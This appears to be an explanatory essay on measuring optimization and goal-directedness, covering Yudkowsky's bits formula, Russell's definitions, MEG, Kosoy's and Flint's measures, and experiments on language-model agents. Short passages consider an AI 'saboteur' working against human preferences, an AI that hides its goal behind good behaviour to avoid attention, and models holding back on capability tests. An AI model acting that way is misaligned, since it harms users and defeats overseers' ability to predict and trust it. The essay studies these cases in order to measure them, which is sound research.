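# Measuring optimization by a system's own goals or by human preferences

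## Optimization as a score against a ranking of outcomes

In writing on AI safety, optimization means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high on some list of preferences. A chess program optimizes when it turns an even position into a win, and engineers optimize when they turn steel and rubber into a car that drives. Natural selection also optimizes, because it produces animals that are good at surviving, even though it has no plans. Researchers would like to measure optimization because many arguments about dangerous AI start from a machine that does a lot of it, but they have not agreed on a method. According to *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and people tend to feel they know one when they see it.

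### A number for hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the best-known measure in two 2008 blog essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. It is based on the idea that optimizers produce outcomes that make up a tiny fraction of what is possible. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and hardly any of the ways to arrange that many atoms make a car. Even shuffling the parts of the air conditioner would almost always make the Corolla worse. Other designs would be faster or safer, so the Corolla is not optimal, but its designers still had to find one of the rare arrangements that work as well as it does.

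To get a number out of this, start with the set of outcomes that might have come about. Then rank them from best to worst. This ranking is the preference ordering, and it contains nothing except places: it carries no information about how much better first place is than second. Then choose a baseline, a probability distribution over the same outcomes that describes what would tend to happen if nothing were optimizing. Now suppose that outcome x is the one that occurred. Add up the baseline probabilities of x and of every outcome that ranks level with it or above it. The sum is the chance of doing at least this well by luck, and the optimization power of x is that chance on a logarithmic scale:

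OP(x) = −log₂ P(x′ ⪰ x)

Here P is the baseline probability, and x′ ⪰ x means "some outcome x′ at least as good as x". The score is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A result with one chance in 1,024 scores 10 bits, and a result with one chance in a million scores about 20. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the raw probabilities soon become unmanageable. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

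Yudkowsky also treats a high score as evidence that an optimizer is present, because such a result would be very surprising without one. A reader of the second essay pointed out that if we knew in advance that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against an optimizer, even though it is unlikely by chance. So the score measures how hard a result is to get by luck, and what we can infer about the cause depends on what else we know.

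A small case shows the formula at work. Take eight outcomes, A to H, each with a baseline probability of 1/8, and suppose that a system brings about B. If the ranking runs in alphabetical order, B is second best. Two outcomes out of eight are at least as good, so the score is −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. Now leave the system and the result alone and change only the ranking:

| Ranking, best to worst | Outcomes at least as good as B | Baseline probability | Score for B |
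|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E F G H | A, B | 2/8 | 2 bits |
| B A C D E F G H | B | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| H G F E D C B A | all except A | 7/8 | 0.19 bits |
| A C D E F G H B | all eight | 8/8 | 0 bits |

The same event is a perfect success in the second row and worth nothing in the last. There are 40,320 ways to rank eight outcomes without ties. Averaged over all of them, every outcome, including B, scores 1.09 bits, so the formula does not distinguish between outcomes without a particular ranking.

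The score also depends on the baseline. If A and B together had an even chance of happening anyway, B would earn 1 bit in the first row instead of 2. It is not obvious what "nothing optimizing" should mean. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky counts the possible states, so the score depends on how many outcomes are listed. Adding eight outcomes, all worse than B, raises B's score from 2 bits to 3. Probabilities are harder to inflate, because an outcome that would never have happened adds almost nothing to the sum. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, suggests using a reference agent as the baseline, perhaps one that does nothing and lets the environment run its course. People also use baselines without noticing. Yudkowsky remarks that an answer that seems obvious to a human already looks likely to that human, so a machine that finds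 it seems to have achieved little, although a chimpanzee might never have found it.

### Any result comes top of some ranking

The formula does not rule out moving B to the top of the list after the fact, although doing so looks like cheating. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a coin flipped 30 times, asking how anyone could know that no mind wanted the exact sequence of heads and tails that came up. There are about a billion possible sequences, so if that one is ranked above all the others, it scores 30 bits. It is a thousand times less probable than the one-in-a-million target.

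The trick works for any event that nobody could have predicted in detail. With a fine enough description, that includes nearly every event, such as where a boulder stops or how a cloud breaks up. The trick fails only for outcomes with a baseline probability close to 1. An outcome x can score at most −log₂ P(x) bits on any ranking, so these outcomes score close to zero on all of them.

This is the worry about observer-relativity, meaning that a measured quantity depends on choices made by the person measuring it. It came up immediately in the comments on *Optimization*, where a commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin wrote that without a narrow enough prior on possible preferences, "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences", but added that this seems to cause little trouble in practice. The Dovetail wiki lists the same problem among its difficult cases, under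 the name "trivial optimization targets". It says the problem is not a serious challenge, but that a good definition should clear it up.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take it much more seriously in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. On the account they adopt, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to what it senses. They argue that checking any of these four requirements depends on a choice that the system itself does not settle. Goals are the clearest case. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling down the hill. Separating meaningful goals from these requires a further principle, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary.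 Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later. Their examples show that some choice is unavoidable, but it is a stronger claim that all choices are equally good, and they mention predictive power as one possible way to choose.

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contrasts prediction with steering. Two minds that predict very well will tend to agree, because there is only one reality to check predictions against, but two minds that steer very well may head for different places. Steering has no comparable standard in the world, so whoever scores it has to supply a destination.

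How to define optimization matters beyond specialists because arguments about AI rely heavily on the idea of a "powerful optimizer". In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky calls the notion of a powerful optimization process "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He wanted to avoid disputes over whether machines are really intelligent. If a program's outputs lead to the death of everyone in the solar system, its being "mechanical" is irrelevant, and what matters is how strongly it can influence the future. The Dovetail page gives the same reason for wanting a definition, namely that powerful AI is dangerous because it can strongly optimize its environment.

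For that to work, "this machine is a powerful optimizer" has to be a fact about the machine. If it is true only relative to a ranking, and anyone may pick the ranking, then it is also true of the coin, and nothing alarming follows from it. A sceptic can likewise choose a ranking on which a machine that has just done something terrible scores 0 bits.

A quantity can be meaningful even if it is relative. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but anyone asking how bad a car crash was knows to use the speed of one car relative to the other. An optimization score similarly depends on a ranking of outcomes, but someone still has to say whose ranking is relevant.

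### Their objectives or ours

The obvious candidates are the system's own ranking and that of the people who have to live with the results. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, has been setting the two side by side for years, for instance in the slides of a 2019 talk (Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*) and in an article for a general audience, BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*. As Russell tells it there, the founders of the field began with a sensible idea about people: humans are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. They then carried the idea over to machines. Russell sets a second definition beside that one, about benefit instead of intelligence and about our objectives instead of the machines':

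- Machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve *their* objectives.
- Machines are beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve *our* objectives.

Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) calls the intelligence definition "unary" because it concerns only the machine, and the benefit definition "binary" because it relates the machine to the humans it serves. Russell thinks the field should build machines that satisfy the benefit definition.

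Russell was proposing what to build, so his definitions need some adapting before they can measure anything. A system-goal measure scores a system against the goals that an observer attributes to it. This is somewhat wider than Russell's definition of intelligence, because he holds that machines have no objectives of their own and pursue the ones we put in. The goals that best account for a system's behaviour might be ones that nobody put there, and working out what they are is a task in itself. A human-preference measure scores a system's effects against what people want, whatever the system is aiming at. In the example with eight outcomes, suppose a machine ranks them alphabetically and brings about B, which the people affected rank last. The machine scores 2 bits on a system-goal measure and 0 bits on a human-preference measure.

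### What an ordering leaves out

Both of Russell's definitions depend on what we can *expect* of a machine's actions, but Yudkowsky's formula only scores an outcome after it has happened. Most actions could lead to any of several outcomes, each with some probability, and a ranking of outcomes is not always enough to compare two such sets of possibilities.

Suppose A is the best outcome, B the second best and C the third best. One plan gives an even chance of A or C, while another gives B for certain. Which plan is better depends on where B's value falls between the other two. If A is worth 10, B is worth 9 and C is worth 0, the gamble averages 5 and the safe plan is better. If B is worth only 1, the gamble is better, even though the ordering of the outcomes is the same.

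A utility function supplies the missing information by assigning each outcome a number that also expresses how much better one outcome is than another. Russell traces the idea to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century and credits its modern form to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be treated as maximizing the expected value of a utility function. One condition, transitivity, is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so only comparisons between differences in utility are meaningful.

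Averaging the bits is one way to try to avoid utilities, but the result ignores how much better one outcome is than another. With eight equally likely outcomes, A scores 3 bits, B scores 2 and C scores about 1.42, so the gamble averages 2.21 and beats the safe plan. The gamble wins whether B is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C, because the spacing between the scores comes from the baseline. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* takes a similar approach and finds that turning an ordering into bits and adding them up amounts to maximizing a reward. It concludes that the ordering alone may not be much use, since most environments of interest involve chance.

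Yudkowsky had seen part of this in 2008. Both essays suggest that, given a utility function, one can score a plan by the share of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high. That share depends on the observer's own probabilities, so an observer who knows less than the planner will tend to underrate the plan.

A score in bits also doesn't measure how much is at stake. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. If both settings are equally likely, forcing the switch to the right one scores 1 bit, compared with 30 for the coin that landed in a "wanted" sequence.

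More recent work sometimes assigns numerical values to outcomes from the start. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a "Boltzmann optimizer", which begins with a probability distribution over states and shifts probability towards those with higher value. Optimizing power is a parameter set in advance here, whereas Yudkowsky's formula calculates it afterwards as a score. In the paper's example with four states, the distribution is unchanged at power 0, the two best states become more likely at power 1, and only the best state becomes more likely at power 10. A Boltzmann rule multiplies each state's starting probability by an exponential of power times value, so doubling every value has the same effect as doubling the power. To compare the power of two systems with different goals, an observer must therefore also choose how large a unit of value is for each.

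The system-goal measure and the human-preference measure can each use an ordering or a utility function. They differ in where the ranking comes from. This difference matters because some arguments for AI risk may depend on the machine having goals of its own, while others may depend only on its effects being bad for people. Scoring by human preferences might remove the observer's choice, or might only move it, since someone must still decide which people count and what they want. A dangerous machine could also score low on either measure, and the two measures may miss different machines.

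## Scoring a system by the goals it pursues

The best reason to score a system against its own goals is that a correct goal helps people predict what the system will do in new situations, while a record of its effects covers only the past. Suppose two delivery robots have each carried the mail across a building a thousand times without a mistake. One heads for the mail room from wherever it is, and the other repeats a fixed series of turns. Any measure based on their deliveries so far gives them the same score. But if someone locks a door on the usual route, the first robot will look for another way, and the second will drive into the door.

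In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind give the example of a hibernating bear, which acts as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people guess what bears will do as the climate changes. The researchers want similar predictions for AI because nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet.

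The quality of the prediction depends on the goal it is based on. Every behaviour fits some goal, so people who attribute goals need a way to tell good attributions from bad ones.

### Goals that pay for themselves

According to Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, an observer who suspects that an optimizer is at work uses some of the evidence to establish that, some to infer what the optimizer prefers, and some to estimate how powerful it is. These conclusions should then predict the rest of the evidence, and the gain in accuracy has to exceed the evidence used to reach them. Yudkowsky calls the surplus an "epistemic profit".

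Suppose you want to describe everything you have seen to a friend in as few bits as possible. You may begin by stating what some mind wants and how powerful it is, but this is worth doing only if it shortens the whole message. It doesn't for the coin from the previous section, which landed in one particular sequence over 30 flips. Listing the flips takes 30 bits. Naming the sequence that a mind allegedly wanted also takes 30 bits, and claiming that such a mind exists takes a few more.

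A strong chess player passes this test. Suppose the player has won 100 games in which, as far as anyone could tell beforehand, each side was equally likely to win. Listing the results takes 100 bits. If explaining that the player tries to win and nearly always can takes 40 bits, the explanation shortens the message by almost 60 bits and also predicts the next game.

Yudkowsky also requires that there be no better description of the system that avoids talk of optimization. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so, and we gain nothing by adding that it wants to. Describing a system by its goals is most useful when we can predict the result but not the steps. For example, most people playing against a chess champion could predict that they would lose, even though few could predict the champion's next ten moves.

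Philosophers call this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, a term that Yudkowsky's essay borrows from Daniel Dennett. Dennett held that people may attribute beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so helps to predict it. In principle, a physicist could instead predict a chess computer's moves from the voltages in its circuits, and an engineer could predict them from its program. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes Dennett's view as being that people turn to goals when a system is too complex for a physical or design explanation. Yudkowsky's procedure adds a penalty for each goal that an observer attributes.

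Whether it is useful to describe a system as having a goal depends partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance to predict humans, since it could model our brains like the moving parts of a machine. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) interpret Dennett as saying that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only the question of how well that description fits.

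### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), scores a system's decisions by how well an observer can predict them from the hypothesis that they optimize a particular utility function.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse can see where the cheese is, then moves left or right. The utility function is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time.

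The observer starts by working out what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. A perfect one would always go the right way, but a mouse can want cheese and still blunder, so MacDermott and colleagues include a model for every level of success. Each model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Many policies achieve the same average utility, and the observer picks the most random of them, the one with the highest entropy. This keeps the observer from assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. For a single decision, the chosen policies all have the same form:

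π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

Here, s is the situation, d is an action, E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of taking that action in that situation, and β is the rationality parameter. When β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes more likely, and when β is negative, the worst action is the most likely.

Next, the observer finds the β that best predicts the real mouse. The odds of going the right way are e^β to e^−β, and the mouse's actual odds are 4 to 1, which gives β = ln 2, or about 0.69. The last step is to compare this prediction with pure guesswork:

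MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n) ) ]

In this formula, π is the mouse's actual policy, the sum runs over all its decisions D in situations S, and n is the number of actions available at each decision. For the 80% mouse, the best model has an average log-probability of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing averages ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. In bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1.

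| Chance of heading for the cheese | Average utility | Best β | MEG | MEG with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1.47 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0% | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 | −0.69 |

A mouse that moves predictably can still score 0. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time, but it scores 0 for cheese because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict which way the mouse turns. If the utility function rewards being on the left instead, the same mouse scores the full 0.69.

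MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure:

- **Units do not matter.** Multiplying the utility function by any number except 0, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged. If someone doubles all the utilities, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. This avoids a difficulty with the Boltzmann optimizer in the previous section, where doubling every value had the same effect as doubling the optimizing power.
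- **The score has limits.** It is never below 0, and a policy that acts completely at random scores exactly 0. The maximum is the sum of log n over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal one. Ten choices between two actions allow a score of up to 6.9, because a longer task offers more chances to see evidence of a goal.
- **There is no goal without influence.** If a system's decisions cannot affect a utility function, its score for that function is 0. A mouse in a grid with no cheese therefore scores 0 for cheese.

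Often the observer doesn't know which utility function to test. For example, they might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. The observer then scores the system against a class of utility functions and keeps the highest score.

The goal that best fits a system's behavior can differ from the one its designers had in mind. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent had to reach a target area without being blown off a cliff. They enlarged the target area from one square to four and measured an agent that always acted optimally. Its score for the official goal fell as the target grew, because doing well became easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that goal. But the score stayed high when they searched over many possible goals. The agent always went to the nearest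 target squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better than the official one.

### A perfect servant and a perfect saboteur

The bottom half of the table mirrors the top. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs towards it, since the cheese's position predicts both mice's movements equally well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They regard MEG as a measure of how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and never getting the cheese is no more accidental than always getting it. The symmetry also follows from the first property they prove, because the multiplier can be negative. Multiplying a utility function by −1 makes the best outcome the worst without changing any score.

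If the MEG formula uses human utility, an AI that always chooses the best action for people and one that always chooses the worst both get the maximum score, as long as each situation has exactly one best action and one worst action. MEG correctly shows that human welfare explains what each AI does, but it does not show which one harms people. Yudkowsky's optimization power avoids this problem when people's preferences supply the ranking, because the harmful AI brings about the lowest-ranked outcome and scores 0 bits.

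The footnote also suggests fixing this by making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than acting at random. The last column of the table shows the resulting scores. MacDermott and colleagues use the unsigned version for simplicity. The missing sign does little harm when attributing goals, because the best β for the saboteur is negative, which shows that it works against the goal.

MEG measures how well a utility function explains a system's choices, so even the signed version does not measure how much good or harm the system does. Because the score does not depend on the units of utility, an AI that reliably costs its users a cent can get the same negative score as one that reliably kills them.

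### Keeping out arbitrary goals

MEG avoids arbitrary goals by limiting what a goal can be about. If utility functions may refer to the system's own actions, any deterministic system can get the maximum score, because an observer can write a function that rewards exactly what the system did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore look at goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. The observer still has to choose the variables, and MacDermott and colleagues admit that the score depends heavily on this choice. If a system pursues a goal involving a variable the observer left out, its score may be misleadingly low.

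Another solution is to charge for the goal. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the behaviour that achieves it. A policy π has "goal-directed intelligence" of at least g if there is some utility function U, and some set of beliefs ζ about the environment, such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

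C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g

C is complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. One version of the measure also counts the time and memory the program needs. D(ζ) is a penalty on the beliefs, and it increases as they depart from a standard starting point that favours simple environments. So g is the complexity of the simplest policy that would do as well as the system does, minus the complexity of the goal and the penalty on the beliefs.

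Suppose that the rules of chess and the aim of winning take 1,000 bits to write down, and that the simplest program that plays as well as a certain champion takes 100,000. The champion then scores about 99,000 bits, minus the bits needed to describe the champion's beliefs. A machine that prints one particular sequence of 30 coin flips scores about zero, because the goal of printing that sequence takes about as many bits to state as a program that prints it. Any goal of the form "do exactly what this system does" also gives a score of about zero, because it is about as complex as the behaviour it explains. A rock that rolls downhill has a simpler goal, but it still scores low because it reaches the bottom by doing nothing, which is about the simplest policy there is.

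With the goal and beliefs fixed, Kosoy's measure is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power applied to policies instead of outcomes, with simple policies counted as more probable. If U is human utility, the measure distinguishes the servant from the saboteur, because every policy does at least as well as the saboteur's and the saboteur therefore scores zero. But an observer who can choose the goal can attribute the opposite of human utility to the saboteur. That goal takes only a few more bits to describe than human utility, so the saboteur's score becomes high again.

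The drawback is that nobody has a general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. It is also unclear whether a high score identifies a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined beliefs and utility functions. Kosoy later thought the formal version was false, but suggested that another version might work.

Xu and Rivera wanted a measure that is easier to compute than a search for the one goal that fits a policy best. They count a policy as goal-directed to the extent that it is likelier to arise from drawing a goal at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it than from drawing a policy at random. A contrived goal that suits only one policy makes little difference, because it will rarely be drawn. They also use a stricter version with "sparse" goals, which reward only a few states and so require planning ahead. They trained a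 classifier to tell policies produced in these two ways apart in 10,000 small, randomly generated environments. The best clue was how often a policy stayed where it was, since policies that served a goal tended to keep moving. This pattern makes sense, but it also shows that a test that is easy to compute can be crude.

Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a much larger set, and that keeps doing so despite disturbances. This definition needs neither a utility function nor a penalty for complexity. Builders with a blueprint are an example. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders rebuild it and still finish the house. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. Billiard balls in motion are not one either, because moving one ball changes where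 they all come to rest.

The 30 coin flips also fail Flint's test, because another 30 flips would produce a different sequence. An observer therefore cannot declare that whatever happened was the target. The two delivery robots differ on this test too, and a disturbance such as a locked door reveals the difference.

However, Flint's definition includes many things that most people would not say have goals, such as trees. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system, and adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes it a stronger one. Flint accepts these cases and treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems. Readers have found harder cases. One suggested that a metal bar would qualify because its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern. Another pointed out that an observer can make the set of starting points as large as they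 like by adding irrelevant variables that always return to zero. Testing a system with repeated disturbances therefore rules out goals invented after the fact, but not goals that are trivially easy to achieve.

### Tests on language models

Language models pose a further problem, because they often fail at tasks. A failure may mean that the model is not pursuing the goal, or that it is pursuing the goal and lacks the skill. MEG gives a clumsy but determined agent a low score either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the capabilities it has:

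GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement was noisy. Suppose two random blocks make a 15 cm tower on average, and a model measures well enough to build a 17 cm tower but builds a 16 cm one. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that does worse than random gets a negative score, so this score, unlike MEG, distinguishes pursuing a goal from working against it.

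To measure the models' capabilities, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately and simulated how well a model would do if it used all its skills fully. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that have since been replaced by stronger ones. Most of the eight did not use their full capabilities, even with five blocks or fewer. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building without doing so.

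The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. All the tasks involved stacking blocks, though, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of work. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not bring it to its full ability.

The method assumes that models try harder on the small tests than on the large tasks. A model that held back equally on both would seem less capable than it is, so its score would be too high. The score also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have given models other aims, such as keeping their answers short, which could conflict with measuring blocks carefully.

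A later experiment found signs of such a competing aim. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They showed it whole grids as text, each between 7 and 15 squares wide, and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. One would expect this of a system that responds to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

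Arghal and colleagues then added a key. In some grids the model needed it to open a door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. In others they removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of all moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those headed towards the key, though some would have done so by chance.

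Another grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model with no preference between the routes would do so about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, that gap could easily be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the goal in the prompt conflicted with associations from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The goal of reaching the square explains nearly everything the model did in the grid with the key, and a slight pull towards keys helps explain the rest.

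The model may have made some wrong moves because it represented the grid incorrectly. To check, Arghal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Their better probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one, which supports the idea that the model often pursued the right goal with mistaken beliefs. But there are only four possible moves, so some of these matches must be luck. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were right in the real grid, compared with 82.5% in the reconstructed one.

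In these experiments the researchers knew the goal because they had written it into the prompt. Inferring a goal from behaviour is harder. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same model in a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door, and estimated from its moves how much it valued each state of the game. They then used these estimates to predict moves they had set aside. The predictions were right 45.2% of the time when the model reasoned before moving and 29.2% when it had to move at once, compared with 25% for random guessing.

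Their method compares moves by looking only one step ahead, which may explain part of the failure. But it recovered much more structure from a planner that always moved optimally, which suggests that the model's choices were less consistent than the planner's. Okcu and colleagues describe three moves that no plausible goal would predict, in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall.

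### One model, many instructions

A language model can write a love letter in one conversation and a legal threat in the next. Looking for a single goal in such a system may seem pointless, since every prompt gives it a new one.

MacDermott and colleagues answer that the observer should include the instruction in the definition of the goal. For example, a model might operate a lift and always follow its prompts, half of which are instructions to go to the top floor and half to the bottom. A utility function that depends only on the lift's final position cannot predict the model's moves, so the model scores 0. If the utility function instead rewards a match between the position and the instruction, it predicts every move, and the model scores 0.69, the maximum. The calculation is the same as for the mouse, with the instruction in place of the cheese's position. On this view, the model's one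 goal is to follow the instruction in the prompt.

The answer works for the lift, but it again allows arbitrary goals. A second model might respond to each of a thousand instructions with a fixed but senseless result. An observer could write a utility function that lists the instructions and rewards whatever the model does in response to each one. If the observer allows every possible utility function, the second model also gets the maximum score. Kosoy's penalty for complexity would help, because a list of a thousand unrelated results is about as long as a description of the behaviour itself, whereas "Do what the instruction asks" is short for anyone who can already interpret the instructions.

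Some tendencies may also persist across prompts. GPT-OSS-20B collected useless keys although none of the prompts told it to, so describing it as only following instructions would leave out this behavior.

### What behaviour leaves open

A goal that fits everything a system has done may still be wrong about what it will do next. Rajcic and Søgaard ask what goal a mouse is pursuing. It might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or even something yellow. In a grid with one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same moves. Their predictions differ only when somebody changes the cheese, and the purpose of attributing a goal was to predict what the mouse would do then.

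Knowing the goal is not always enough either, because what a system does also depends on what it believes. Bellot and colleagues show this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its observers know that it aims for the best average result, and they know that it has learned correctly how well each treatment works on the patients it has seen. Now some new patients arrive who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The AI might have either of two models of how blood pressure affects the outcome. Both models fit all the earlier data exactly:

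| | Treatment A works | Treatment B works | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The observers cannot tell which model the AI has learned, so they cannot predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can sometimes rule out some choices if the new condition was already common in the earlier data. This would be a safety guarantee if the excluded choices were the dangerous ones. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But if the AI knows only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any choice.

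These results assume that the observers know the goal. The AI might instead have learned a proxy, such as its own notion of health, which usually agrees with the medical test that its designers use. If the observers know nothing about how closely the two agree, they again can't infer anything from the AI's record about its choices in a new situation. If they know that the AI counts a patient as healthy at least 90% of the time when the test does, they can draw weaker conclusions than if they knew the goal. In the medical example, the original data implied that the AI could rate treatment B at most 0.4 worse than treatment A, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. With the proxy, that limit rises to 0.64.

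Looking inside a system might reveal which goal it pursues when its behaviour doesn't, but goals are hard to find there. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to identify each network's task from its weights. They did no better than chance, which they think is because very different weights can serve the same goal. Arghal and colleagues had more success with probes, but these read the model's activity while it was working, and they recovered a rough map and the next few moves rather than a goal.

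Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score like MEG describes how well a system fits the framework chosen to model it. This is a fair description of MEG, and the paper that introduced it also says that the score depends on the choice of variables. Some attributions are still better than others, though. An observer can describe the second delivery robot as heading for the mail room, but that description does not enable the robot to get past a locked door.

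A system that hides its goal is harder to deal with, because its record misleads every observer in the same way. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a program that infers an agent's goal from the first part of its path. The program assumes that the agent takes a nearly shortest route to one of the goals on a fixed list. The paper acknowledges that if an agent took an adversarial route, its behaviour would no longer reveal its intention. If a delivery robot carried the mail only to avoid attracting attention, an observer who saw a thousand perfect deliveries would have good reason to conclude, wrongly, that its goal was to deliver the mail.

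## Scoring a system by what people want

Someone who is wrong about why a delivery robot carries the mail can still see whether the mail arrives and whether the robot runs anyone over. For many purposes that is enough. Chocolate poisons dogs at doses that people eat safely, so toxicologists specify the animal when they describe its toxicity. They can do this without attributing a goal to the chocolate, and the danger to dogs is real even though it depends on the animal. The danger of an AI system also depends on who might be harmed, so a measure of it should refer to the people the system might hurt.

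A measure based on human preferences applies even to systems whose goals are hidden or confused, or that have no goals. This is an advantage because goals are hard to infer from behaviour or from a network's weights. The measure also distinguishes the perfect servant from the perfect saboteur, which got the same MEG score. However, someone has to decide which people count and find out what they want.

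### Russell's case for machines that are unsure

Most AI research has followed what Russell calls the standard model: people give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works for chess, where the rules define winning. Outside games, people can rarely write down everything they care about. Russell's slides give the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and whose food then turned to gold too. In BBC Science Focus, Russell gives the modern example of social media, saying that fairly simple algorithms for maximizing clicks have pushed hundreds of millions of people towards extreme political views. People can reset a stupid machine and try again, but they may not be able to reset one that is more capable than its designers.

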